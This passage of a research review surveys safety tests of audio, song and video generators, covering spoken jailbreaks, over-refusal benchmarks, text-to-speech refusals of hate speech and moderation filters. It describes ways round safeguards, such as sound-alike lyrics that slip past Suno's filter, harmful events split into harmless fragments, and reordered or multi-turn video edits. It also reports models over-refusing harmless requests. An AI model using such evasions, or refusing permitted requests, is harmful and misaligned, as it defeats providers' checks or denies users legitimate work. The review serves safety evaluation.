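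Chen and colleagues instead compared finished models, which differ in many other ways. One of them, InteractiveOmni, had a loose link between speech and text, with estimated divergences above 3. Under the older account, it should have been much less safe in speech than in text. But its harmfulness score for plain requests rose only from 0.07 in text to 0.09 in speech, and its score for the persuasive jailbreak fell from 0.83 to 0.35. Perhaps it understood the long spoken jailbreaks poorly. The two accounts could also both be right about different models, since we can't use the limit to predict the safety of a model in which speech and text are far apart.

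### Newer models and human voices

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-realtime-2, two versions of Gemini 3.1 and Gemma 4. Volunteers recorded harmful requests and stereotypes in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as "safe by accident" if it was harmless only because the tested model had misunderstood the recording.

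| Model | Unsafe | Borderline | Safe by accident | Understood and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 5.4% | 12.4% | 2.8% | 79.4% |
| Voxtral | 21.9% | 18.4% | 0.8% | 58.9% |

GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate, but Qwen3-Omni had the highest share of answers that were safe for the right reason. The unsafe rate alone would overstate GPT-realtime-2's safety, since some of its answers were safe only because it hadn't understood the request.

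The same study supports part of the older account. Savoldi and colleagues also gave the models written requests with a recording of silence or background noise attached. Nearly all the open models gave harmful or borderline answers more often than they did to text alone, by up to 20 percentage points for Voxtral. Because the harmful words were still in writing, neither a mistranscription nor a persuasive voice can explain this increase. The mere presence of audio seems to have weakened the effect of the models' safety tuning.

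Spoken requests generally raised the open models' rates of unsafe answers further. That comparison is less clean because the volunteers spoke the harmful content but wrote a short follow-up question, so the format changed as well as the medium. Unsafe answers were also about twice as common in the other four languages (10.0%) as in English (5.1%). Peng and colleagues found the opposite with older models and translated requests, which makes poor understanding a more likely explanation for those models' low rates outside English.

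Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, found that models such as Gemini 3 and Qwen3-Omni were little less likely to refuse plain harmful requests in speech than in text. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%). Jailbreaks spread over several turns pushed refusal rates in text below 15% for most models and were somewhat less effective in speech.

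But other safety behaviours carried over less well. The researchers asked models to repeat, format or save details such as account numbers and access keys, which the models should have declined to do. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 23.9% of cases when the request was in text, 77.7% when it was in clean speech and 81.2% when the voices and background sounds varied. Because the same model kept one safety behaviour in speech and lost much of another, a developer can't assume that a model that refuses spoken threats has kept the rest of its safety tuning.

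### Harm that only the sound reveals

In most of these tests, a transcript would contain everything the model needs to pass. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) describes this as a limitation of its 588 pairs of spoken requests, since a model could pass by turning each recording into words and ignoring the rest of the sound. Such a model would miss the problem with the condolence song set to a circus march, because the problem is in the music.

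Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of requests whose words were harmless and whose risk came from the voice or the surroundings. In one, an adult's or a child's voice asks how to drill holes in a wall, and the model should tell the child to get an adult to help. Other requests came from angry speakers or people with slurred speech. The researchers reminded every model that the speaker and background might matter, without saying which cue to look for.

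They also asked the models direct questions, such as whether the speaker was a child. In a further test, they wrote the cue out in words next to the request. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

| Cue | Identified when asked | Acknowledged in its answer | Acknowledged when written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
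| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro could usually tell that a child was speaking, and it usually gave a suitable answer when the request stated this in writing. But it often failed to adjust its answer when only the voice showed that the speaker was a child. The gap was wider in Qwen3-Omni, which identified a child's voice 90% of the time when asked but took it into account in only 0.5% of its answers. Jo and colleagues found a similar problem with instruments and emotions, where the information reached the language model but didn't affect its answer.

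Anger was different because Gemini 3 Pro addressed it in only about a third of answers even when the cue was in writing, so better audio recognition alone wouldn't fix the problem. Human listeners identified the anger in 91.2% of recordings, so unconvincing synthetic voices are unlikely to explain the result. When three people recorded some of the same scripts, the results changed by at most 3.2 percentage points.

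The scoring was strict. An answer earned credit only if it mentioned the cue, so general safety advice that happened to suit a child didn't count. In some cases the right answer is also debatable. An angry person who asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife may be making dinner after a bad day at work, and might not welcome being told to calm down.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tests over-refusal using speech that seems harmful alone but harmless once the listener notices the background sound. A request for the quickest way to "get rid of them all", for instance, would be alarming in a quiet room but much less so beside a buzzing wasps' nest.

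The researchers used Sora 2 to generate videos of 50 scenes from farming, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports, and kept only the soundtracks. They made ten spoken lines for each scene, then varied the speaker's gender, emotion and speed to produce 3,000 recordings. Several language models checked written descriptions of the scenes and lines. People checked a sample and judged 92.0% of the lines harmful when heard alone and 95.3% harmless when heard with the background sound.

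All 12 models refused some of the harmless combinations, at rates from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Flash refused 43.8% and GPT-Audio 42.8%. The researchers designed every recording to be misleading, so these rates don't estimate how often the models refuse ordinary requests.

A low over-refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands context. Yang and colleagues combined over-refusal with the share of lines that each model refused when it heard them without a background:

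score = 2 × *T* × (1 − *O*) ÷ (*T* + 1 − *O*)

*T* is the share of harmful lines that the model correctly refused, and *O* is its over-refusal rate. We can calculate from the published scores that GPT-Audio-Mini refused only about 26% of the harmful lines, so its over-refusal rate of 20.2% should not count in its favor. Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each refused about 83% of the harmful lines, but Gemini refused far more of the harmless combinations.

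Qwen2-Audio may have understood the scenes better, or the background noise may have stopped it from recognising the words. A useful control would pair the same lines with equally loud sounds that don't make them harmless. Without that control, the difference between the two models is hard to interpret.

When the researchers added a written description of the background, the average over-refusal rate fell in every model. The models could therefore use context better in writing than in sound, as Wang and colleagues also found. Prompting three models to reason about the scene before answering also reduced over-refusal, but a system prompt that stressed safety raised it, in some cases to 100%.

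Emotion in the voice had no consistent effect on over-refusal. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, over-refusal was 65.8% with neutral voices and 68.5% with happy ones. For Qwen3-Omni, it was higher with neutral voices (49.8%) than with happy ones (44.5%). As in the study by Feng and colleagues, a developer would need to measure the effect of emotion separately for each model.

### What listening tests show about song generators

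None of these tests included singing. Wang and colleagues put classical music behind some of the speech, and one group of audio jailbreaks tested by Peng and colleagues had background music, but the requests were spoken. The results therefore can't show whether a melody makes a model more likely to overlook a threat, or whether a growled chorus makes it refuse harmless lyrics.

Researchers could record people singing harmful requests, but this would be unpleasant. About 62% of the volunteers who answered a questionnaire from Savoldi and colleagues were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves speaking harmful content, and only half of all participants agreed to release theirs. A synthetic singing voice would avoid this problem and let researchers compare the same verse as text, speech and song.

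The existing results are most useful to a developer who wants an audio-language model to check finished songs. Because models often identify a cue only when asked about it, the developer should ask specific questions, such as whether the singer sounds amused by the disaster in the lyrics. A general question about whether the song is harmful would probably miss more. Even specific questions may not work well for emotion, since the best model Wang and colleagues tested identified anger only 64.3% of the time. The checker could also block many harmless performances. Seven of the 12 models Yang and colleagues tested over-refused most often on scenes from shows, which are probably the closest to songs in which a performer plays a character.

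We can learn much less from these tests about whether a generator will sing harmful lyrics. When a request was harmful, a model could pass by refusing or by including a warning in its answer, but a generator such as SongGen never learned to do either. It makes more sense to ask whether safety carries over when a generator is built on a chatbot that already has safety tuning. Researchers could ask such a system to write out cruel verses and to sing the same verses, then compare how often it refuses each request.

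## Tests of models that speak and sing

A song generator built on a safety-tuned chatbot might inherit the chatbot's refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this for singing, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it for speech in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*. They asked five text-to-speech systems to read hateful sentences aloud and counted how often each refused.

### Which systems refuse

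Google's standard text-to-speech service and the open-source IndexTTS are conventional systems that only read text aloud. The other three are based on audio-language models. GPT-4o-mini-audio and Qwen-omni-turbo are general assistants, which the researchers told to read the text exactly as written. GPT-4o-mini-tts is a model related to GPT-4o-mini-audio that OpenAI specialised for reading aloud.

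The English sentences were 413 comments from YouTube and Reddit, from a hate-speech collection called Ethos. The 881 Chinese sentences also came from social media. Each system had ten attempts at every sentence. The refusal rates, in per cent, were:

| System | English, all attempts | English, sentences refused ten times out of ten | Chinese, all attempts | Chinese, sentences refused ten times out of ten |
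|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, IndexTTS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 9.9 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 42.8 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 87.0 | 80.1 | 36.1 | 6.3 |

GPT-4o-mini-audio was consistent about most of the English sentences. If it had refused every attempt with the same 87% probability, it would have refused only about 25% of sentences all ten times. It seems to have responded to meaning as well as to particular words, since it still refused more than 60% of the English sentences in which a detector found no harmful word.

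In Chinese, the same model read nearly 94% of the sentences aloud at least once in ten attempts. Chen and colleagues think this is because developers have more English material for safety training. They also suggest that specialising GPT-4o-mini-tts for reading weakened its refusals. That suggestion is plausible but rests on one pair of models.

When Chen and colleagues supplied the English sentences as recordings and asked GPT-4o-mini-audio to repeat them, it refused 97.9% of attempts. Its safety didn't weaken when requests arrived as sound, a possibility raised by the previous tests of listening models. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's system screens incoming audio, so a filter may explain some of the refusals.

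A low refusal rate doesn't always mean that a system read the text faithfully. The researchers scored the toxicity of each transcript from 0 to 1. On the Chinese sentences, the conventional systems averaged 0.8, but Qwen-omni-turbo averaged 0.37 even though it refused almost nothing. It may have softened or garbled some sentences. The researchers may also have missed some refusals, because they counted only answers that began with a known refusal phrase. The scores don't cover how the words were delivered, since they are based on transcripts.

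Chen and colleagues also found, for each of five commercial systems, at least one way to obtain all the hate speech that it had initially refused to read. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no comparable public measurements of refusals by newer speech generators.

### Why a faithful reader has no reason to refuse

A conventional text-to-speech system reads hate speech for the same reason it reads a weather forecast. Its training rewards it for saying the words clearly. *SwanVoice* (2026) gives an example of such a reward:

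reward = ½ × (exp(−*e*) + *s*)

Here *e* is the error rate when a speech recogniser compares the sounds in the recording with those in the target text, and *s* measures how closely the voice matches a reference recording.

Suppose the script is a threat and the voice similarity is 0.9. A perfect reading has an error rate of 0 and a reward of 0.95. If the system softens the threat and a tenth of the sounds differ from the script, the reward is about 0.90. If it declines, nearly all the sounds differ, so the error rate is about 1 and the reward falls to 0.63. A bedtime story would get the same rewards for the same error rates, because neither part of the formula depends on meaning.

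*JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) describes a similar reward, based on word errors and voice similarity. Its developers added scripts with repeated words, phrases and clauses because speech systems tend to make mistakes on long texts and tongue twisters. These scripts make the system more reliable, including when someone asks it to read a long insult.

In *Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (2025), ten professional annotators rated songs from 1 to 5 on overall quality, melody, how well the voice matched the accompaniment, and how accurately the singer followed the lyrics. A song generator that replaced a cruel line with a kind one would lose marks for accuracy.

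Some evidence from sound effects suggests that training a model to follow instructions also makes it follow harmful ones. *TTA-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open text-to-audio models with 300 requests for harmful sounds. One of them, Tango 2, is a version of Tango improved through preference optimisation. Experts rated Tango 2 higher than Tango for how well its audio matched ordinary requests (7.6 against 6.8 out of 10), but people also judged more of its clips toxic (95% against 85%). This is only one pair of models, and the preference training may have changed other things as well.

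Developers could change the target for some scripts so that a refusal scores higher than a reading, but deciding which scripts to include is difficult. A blind person may need to have a threatening letter read aloud, and an audiobook narrator has to read the villain's lines. In both cases a refusal would make the system less useful without protecting anyone. The recording of the villain could still do harm if someone cut out a sentence and sent it to a neighbour, but the system can't detect that when it reads the chapter.

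General assistants can take an explanation into account, but a conventional text-to-speech system receives only the script. Its provider would probably do better to set different rules for different services. For example, a screen reader could read everything to its user, while a service that lets people download and share recordings could run a stricter filter.

### Checking speech before and after publication

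Chen and colleagues tested several such filters on recordings made by bypassing the refusals. With some filters, the provider checks the speech before releasing it, and with the others, a platform checks it after someone has published it.

Many audio-language models produce text along with their speech. A provider can run this text through a moderation program and hold back the audio if the program flags it. On GPT-4o-mini-audio, this caught between 57% and 85% of harmful recordings, depending on how the researchers had obtained them. For one method, which disguised the harmful content, the share caught rose from 72% to 93% when the provider undid the disguise first. The paper therefore gives a range of 57% to 93%, but the top figure assumes that the provider already knows how the content was disguised.

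The test used only one model and 62 sentences that the researchers wrote themselves. Even if each sentence counted as an independent test, a measured rate of 57% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 69%. All the sentences were harmful, so the test didn't measure how often the check would block a harmless one.

A platform usually has to work from a transcript, which can contain errors. In the same study, moderating the transcript caught at least 66% of the recordings, whichever method had produced them. This is higher than the provider's 57%, so better recognition of harm isn't the reason to check before publication.

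Its advantage is that it comes before publication, when the user has had no chance to alter the recording. When the researchers altered recordings in ways meant to be inaudible to people, the platform's average harmfulness scores fell for all five methods. The largest drop was from 0.79 to 0.50, and the smallest was from 0.64 to 0.62.

Platforms could also try to detect synthetic speech. Chen and colleagues tested a detector, AASIST2, which recognised at most 25% of the recordings from GPT-4o-mini-audio. At the threshold where it missed synthetic clips as often as it wrongly flagged human ones, its error rate (the equal error rate) was over 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector therefore tended to rate the synthetic speech as more human than the 10,000 recordings of real people used for comparison.

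Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would be poor at identifying harm, because it would flag a synthetic audiobook as well as a synthetic threat. It would be more useful for labeling recordings or deciding which ones need another check.

For songs, the provider's check corresponds to a lyric filter, which can't detect harm in the tune or delivery.

### Filters that read and generators that respond to sound

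Text can also be a poor guide to a recording because different phrases can sound almost the same. A filter that compares spellings or meanings will treat "ice cream" and "I scream" as different phrases, but a listener may not notice which one is in the lyrics.

Developers of speech systems increasingly use sound as the standard for correct reading. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) compares two ways of calculating the error *e* in the reward:

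reward = 1 − tanh(α × *e*)

The constant α controls how quickly errors reduce the reward. In the conventional version, a program transcribes the speech into ordinary written Japanese and compares it with the script. The newer version compares the transcript and script in kana, the characters that represent pronunciation. The words for "bridge" and "chopsticks" have different written characters but the same kana, "hashi". If the program confuses them, the conventional reward penalises a correct reading. The kana reward does not, but it also treats the two words as the same.

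*Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), a copyright study, investigated whether the sound of lyrics affects song generators too. The song generator Suno rejects English lyrics that it recognises from existing songs, so the researchers rewrote famous lyrics using words that sound similar but have different meanings. They then compared Suno's songs with the originals.

For comparison, they also tried paraphrases, which kept the meaning but changed the sounds, and random words. An audio-language model from OpenAI scored the musical similarity of each generated song to the original from 0 to 1:

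| Lyrics | Songs generated | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike words | about 30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Paraphrase | 8 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Random words | 6 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The researchers conclude that the sound of the lyrics, rather than their wording or meaning, prompts the generator to reproduce a song it has memorised. If so, lyrics that a text filter classes as different from the original could still make the generator reproduce the song.

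Suno accepted altered lyrics and often produced music close to the original, which is strong evidence that its filter was checking something different from what shaped the song. The evidence is much weaker for the rest of the conclusion, that sound matters and meaning doesn't.

### How far the copyright result goes

The paraphrases are the most informative comparison, but there were only eight, based on four songs. The researchers also deliberately changed the vocabulary, broke the rhymes and altered the number of syllables all at once. A line with twice as many syllables will usually need a new rhythm even if sound has no special role in the model, which might explain the very low rhythm score of 0.13. A better control would keep the number of syllables and the stress pattern but change the vowels and consonants.

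The paraphrases also scored 0.60 for melody, compared with 0.10 for random words. They had lost most of the original sounds, so sound can't have been the only cue, and their meaning or some remaining words must have helped the generator reproduce the tune.

The average of 0.91 for sound-alike lyrics may be too high as well. Roh and colleagues also published separate scores for 11 songs. By our calculation, these average about 0.76 for melody, rhythm and harmony, with four songs below 0.65. The Beatles' "Let It Be" averaged only 0.45, close to the average for the paraphrases. Across the 11 songs, similarity in sound correlated only weakly with similarity in music (r = 0.24 to 0.40), which could easily be due to chance.

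A model judged the similarity, and its scores may partly reflect the words. Sound-alike lyrics still sound like the original when sung, so similar syllables could raise the score even if the tunes differ. The researchers showed that mismatched songs scored low, from 12 to 30 out of 100, compared with 65 to 92 for matching ones. But the mismatched songs differed in both lyrics and music, so this check can't show how much each affected the scores.

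Fifteen people also took a listening test in which they were told to ignore the lyrics. They compared songs that a different generator, YuE, made from original lyrics with songs it made from paraphrases. They rated the songs made from the original lyrics as more similar, though the median rating for the English ones was only 2.9 out of 5. The test did not include the sound-alike versions.

Other research gives reasons to be careful with such judges. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, tested five open models on 2,748 clips of generated music. The best model's correlation with expert ratings of quality was 0.31, compared with 0.61 for a single human expert. When choosing the better of two clips, four of the models picked the same position before and after the researchers swapped the clips in 69% to 99% of pairs. Rewording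 the instruction changed one model's correlation with the experts from 0.00 to 0.25.

Roh and colleagues used a closed model as their judge and gave it a different task, so we can't infer its error rate from these figures. The figures do show that a plausible score can depend on things other than the music.

Roh and colleagues tried to explain their result by comparing how YuE's encoder and a separate model designed to capture meaning represent lyrics. Each model turned 13 pairs of original and altered lyrics into lists of numbers. The researchers measured the cosine similarity within each pair, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.90 in YuE and 0.71 in the meaning model. They took this as evidence that YuE represents the sound of lyrics more than their meaning.

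Shared words could explain much of the 0.90 similarity. The researchers took each token's vector from the layer where text enters YuE, then averaged the vectors for each set of lyrics. At that layer, a token has the same vector wherever it appears. Suppose two lines each have eight different words, six of them shared, and all the word vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity of the two averages would be 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, even if the model had no information about sound.

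The altered lyrics did share many words with the originals. In three examples that Roh and colleagues analysed, 60% of the words found in either version appeared in both. If both versions used the same number of different words, about three quarters of each version's words would be shared, as in the example above. For one version of "Gangnam Style", even the meaning model gave a similarity of 0.998, so the rewriting had hardly changed the lyrics.

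Similarity scores from different models also have different scales. To interpret YuE's 0.90, we would need its scores for paraphrased and unrelated lyrics. The song "APT." is a counterexample to the proposed explanation, since its altered lyrics scored only 0.51 in YuE, but Suno's version scored 0.89 for melody. In any case, YuE's encoder result couldn't have fully explained Suno's behaviour, because Suno is a different generator.

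### Chinese lyrics and hate speech

Suno's filter rejected famous English lyrics but accepted exact Mandarin and Cantonese ones, so the researchers didn't need to substitute similar-sounding words in those languages. They generated songs from two sets of unaltered Cantonese lyrics, and the judge gave the songs melody scores of 0.99 and 0.90.

GPT-4o-mini-tts had a similar weakness, refusing 42.8% of attempts in English and none in Chinese. The causes probably differ, because Suno was matching lyrics and the speech system was responding to hateful content. Either company may have improved its coverage since these tests. Even well-designed tests could miss such gaps if they are only in English.

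Roh and colleagues argue, but did not test, that filters for hate speech, threats and private information have the same blind spot as copyright filters. Sound also plays a different role in the two cases. A generator has to recognise something from its training to reproduce a famous tune, but it can deliver a disguised insult just by pronouncing the words closely enough for a listener to hear the insult.

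The second task might be easier, since these systems learn pronunciation. But sung words are often hard to understand, and an insult is unlikely to hurt listeners who can't make it out. Modern filters may also recognise some disguised words. The copyright scores don't measure how often an insult would pass the filter and still be understood.

Researchers could test this with harmless words. They could set up a filter that bans the names of vegetables, ask a generator to sing lines that sound like those names, and have listeners write down what they hear. This would show how often a banned word passed the filter and how often people recognised it.

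A filter could also compare sounds directly. Roh and colleagues tried looking for lyrics that sounded like a protected song but meant something different. This failed because the altered lyrics kept so much of the original sentence structure that the meaning model rated them as similar in meaning too. Similarity in sound alone worked better on the same sample, which had only three examples in each group. It averaged 0.95 for altered lyrics, 0.65 for moderately similar ones and 0.32 for unrelated ones. A sound-based filter would also flag innocent words that sound like insults, so it would need to take the rest of the line into account.

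### No public benchmark for harmful songs

Developers can compare song generators on many aspects of quality, but there appears to be no public benchmark for how often the models produce harmful output, such as sung threats.

*Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) compares a new generator with Suno and other systems on 600 sets of AI-written lyrics and style tags. It reports on musicality, audio quality, how well the songs follow the tags, and whether listeners can make out the lyrics. For *SongBench*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) had music professionals label 11,717 generated songs on seven aspects: vocals, instruments, melody, structure, arrangement, mixing and musicality. A clearly sung threat with a good arrangement could score well on all of these measures.

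Users' votes in Music Arena don't show how generators would respond to harmful requests either, because Kim and colleagues reject those requests before any generator receives them. The Punjabi collection by Kaur and colleagues does label harm in songs, but the songs already existed, and the collection is meant for training detectors.

The nearest equivalent is Wang and colleagues' test of sound effects. Their 300 requests covered hate, violence and self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. At least two people judged each clip, and more joined if they disagreed. Between 70% and 95% of each model's clips were toxic.

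AudioLDM may have had the lowest rate because it was bad at making human sounds. In a separate test of requests involving people, 75% of its clips contained no voice that a program could identify as male or female. A benchmark for songs would need to measure quality as well as harm, because otherwise a generator could look safe when its singing was just unintelligible.

For speech, *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) introduces a collection of more than 10,000 labelled recordings in 17 languages for testing filters. It includes harm that depends on who seems to be speaking, such as misinformation in a public figure's voice. The researchers kept harmful examples only if a speech generator had produced them, so the collection can't show how often generators refuse.

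*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tests generators that produce video with sound. It distinguishes requests in which every input is harmful, only some are, or none is harmful alone but the combination is. The last category would be especially useful for songs, since it would cover sincere lyrics about a flood combined with a style prompt for a jolly circus march. A benchmark could pair that request with one that sets the same lyrics to slow piano.

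Listening would take the most time. For a benchmark with 300 requests and five three-minute songs per request, one person would need 75 hours to hear a single model's results. An automatic judge would be much faster, but researchers would first have to check what it was judging. They could borrow a method from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who changed the clip they played to judges but kept the written request the same. A judge of harmful songs should change its verdict when the piano replaces the circus march, and if it doesn't, it is probably grading only the lyrics.

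## Tests of video generators

Two of the main safety benchmarks for video generators score still frames from each clip and ignore the sound. That made sense when the clips were silent, but OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 can produce dialogue, music, sound effects and background noise together with the picture, as *Omni-Judge* (2026) describes.

### Silent clips in 2024

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested four video generators with 4,400 harmful prompts. Just over half came from real users, GPT-4 wrote 1,230, and jailbreak methods produced the other 845. The prompts covered 12 categories: explicit sexual content, borderline sexual content, violence, gore, public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, illegal activities, disturbing content, misinformation, copyright and "temporal risk". Temporal risk means harm that is visible only when the frames are seen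 in sequence.

The researchers made four clips from each prompt. GPT-4 saw one frame per second, along with the prompt, and scored how well the frames matched a definition of unsafe content. A score above 50% counted as unsafe. Sixty volunteers also watched the full clips, with at least three people judging each one. According to the volunteers, the unsafe rates for half of the categories, in per cent, were:

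| Category | Pika | Gen-2 | Stable Video Diffusion | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual content | 30.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 49.8 |
| Violence | 65.6 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 95.2 |
| Discrimination | 28.7 | 16.2 | 44.7 | 30.7 |
| Political sensitivity | 14.3 | 67.2 | 49.6 | 24.5 |
| Disturbing content | 97.8 | 35.9 | 63.0 | 83.2 |
| Temporal risk | 90.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 59.0 | 40.9 | 46.8 | 52.1 |

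Pika checked only the prompt, Gen-2 checked only the finished video, and Stable Video Diffusion checked both. Open-Sora had no filter. The two generators that checked the finished video let through almost no explicit sexual content. Pika's prompt filter did better on political content, probably because it recognised keywords.

Some of the low rates were due to the generators' limited abilities, not to safety. Pika could produce complex movements, changing subtitles and people who turned into something else. In 2024 the other three generators mostly couldn't, so they failed to make the harmful sequences that the prompts requested, and their rates were 3% to 4%. Miao and colleagues expected the risk to rise as generators improved.

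GPT-4's verdicts usually agreed well with the volunteers', with an average correlation of 0.83. The correlation was lowest for disturbing content, at 0.60. The volunteers judged 97.8% of Pika's clips in that category unsafe, while GPT-4 judged 73.4% unsafe. Miao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 didn't fully understand what frightens people when there is no blood. Of the 12 categories, this one depends most on the feeling a clip arouses, so the result suggests that models may be less reliable at judging emotional tone.

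### Harmless scenes in a harmful order

One clip in the benchmark shows a billboard with the first half of a swear word, then the second half, neither of which is rude alone.

The order of shots can also change who a joke targets. Suppose a clip of a school canteen has three shots: a clown walks in, a boy called Tom drops his lunch, and his classmates laugh. The classmates are laughing at the clown if their laughter comes straight after the clown's entrance, and at Tom if it comes after the dropped lunch.

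A simple filter scores each frame separately and keeps the highest score:

clip score = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ is the score of the first frame and *s*ₙ that of the last. Rearranging the frames doesn't change the highest score, so both versions of the canteen clip get the same result. Taking the average has the same problem, and checking more frames doesn't solve it.

A judge that sees the frames together and in order, as GPT-4 did, could tell the two versions apart, but only if the sample includes the important shots. At one frame per second, a shot lasting 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in the sample. If the meaning depends on two such shots at unrelated points in the clip, the chance that both appear is 16%.

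Miao and colleagues thought one frame per second was enough because the clips of the time changed slowly, and Pika's lasted only three seconds. Newer clips can fit more scenes. In November 2026, Nangia announced a Google model that makes 15-second videos (*Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

GPT-4 agreed well with the volunteers on temporal risk (a correlation of 0.89), but this may also overstate what a filter could do with frames alone, because GPT-4 had the prompt too. The researchers told it to judge only the frames, but the prompt could still have helped it connect them. A platform that receives a finished video usually has no prompt.

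Checking the prompt isn't enough either. A user might ask only for "a funny school lunch with a clown" and let the generator choose the order of events. A user can also split a request across several prompts. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash lets people edit a video over several turns of conversation, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026). An instruction to move the laughter to the end looks harmless when it is checked without the rest of the clip.

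### Videos made from a picture and a sentence

Many generators accept a picture as the first frame and a text prompt describing what should happen next. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-Bench*, built a benchmark of 392 such pairs. In one example, the picture shows two presidential candidates and the prompt is a request for the two people to hug. Both are harmless alone, but the resulting video could mislead voters.

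The researchers searched collections of photographs and videos for suitable first frames. For scenes with two people, they sometimes cut each person out of a separate picture and placed both on a shared background. GPT-4o wrote the texts and people revised them. GPT-4o then gave each finished video an unsafety score based on several of its frames, with higher scores being worse. The figures below are averages of these scores, not the share of videos that were unsafe.

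| Category | I2VGen-XL | CogVideoX | Open-Sora-Plan | Gen-3 Turbo | Kling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 37.2 | 70.8 | 36.4 | 25.3 | 15.8 |
| Violence | 46.1 | 64.7 | 50.4 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| Illegal activities | 33.6 | 56.4 | 45.3 | 23.3 | 34.1 |
| Sexual content | 45.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 19.0 | 42.0 |
| Animal cruelty | 34.2 | 37.8 | 33.5 | 18.3 | 30.2 |
| Hate and discrimination | 16.0 | 19.7 | 21.5 | 9.4 | 13.2 |
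| Privacy | 27.2 | 48.8 | 25.9 | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| Celebrities and politics | 27.4 | 51.1 | 22.4 | 10.3 | 21.2 |
| Copyright and trademarks | 33.7 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Misinformation | 9.2 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 1.0 | 23.2 |
| Average | 31.0 | 44.5 | 33.6 | 17.1 | 24.7 |

Gen-3 Turbo and Kling are commercial services, and their own filters blocked some requests. The benchmark appeared in June 2026, but all five generators date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

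Ma and colleagues see a trade-off between safety and quality. Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest unsafety score but also the lowest quality score, which includes how well a video follows its prompt. CogVideoX had the highest scores for both. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since Kling was safer than I2VGen-XL and also scored higher for quality (59.8 against 50.1).

The low scores for hate and discrimination should be read with some caution, because the benchmark doesn't test contempt conveyed only by a look or facial expression. Because the generators were limited, the researchers asked for obvious actions instead, such as removing someone's religious clothing.

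Ma and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, a text filter, and LlavaGuard, an image filter. They report that filters limited to one medium failed about 80% of the time in seven of the ten categories. The text filter caught 35% of the self-harm prompts and none of the misinformation prompts. It did better on self-harm because some of those texts described the injury openly, so not every input in the benchmark was harmless on its own. A text filter cannot detect the harm in a pair whose text is innocent.

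Newer text filters still have this weakness. *Multi2AV-Safety*, the benchmark for generators that produce video with sound, includes 6,699 harmful requests that contain text. Two recent text filters caught 58% and 53% of them. In many of the requests they missed, the harm may have been in a picture, recording or video that neither filter could examine.

In both *T2VSafetyBench* and *SafeGen-Bench*, rewritten prompts sometimes got past safety measures, but weaker generators often failed to follow them.

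### Judging picture and sound together

*Multi2AV-Safety* goes further than the frame-based benchmarks by having people judge picture and sound together. Its 11,024 requests use every possible combination of text, images, speech and video, and cover violence, sexual content, illegal activities, hate and political content. Three experts with at least four years of experience in AI safety research assessed all 32,592 clips that four generators produced, and gave each a single label.

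Some requests stated the harmful aim openly. Others split a harmful event into fragments that were each harmless but showed the event when put in order. The share of requests that led to a harmful clip, in per cent, was:

| Generator | All requests | Openly harmful | Split into ordered fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 91.7 | 96.2 | 88.0 |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 78.8 | 88.5 | 70.8 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 59.5 |
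| Seedance 2 | 34.0 | 31.2 | 42.1 |

Seedance 2, a commercial service with its own safeguards, produced no video for 3,804 of the requests. It did worse on the fragments than on open requests, and its safeguards may have detected harm more easily when a request stated it openly. The other three, all open models, did somewhat better on the fragments, perhaps because they didn't always assemble the sequence correctly. The comparison isn't exact because the two kinds of request described different events.

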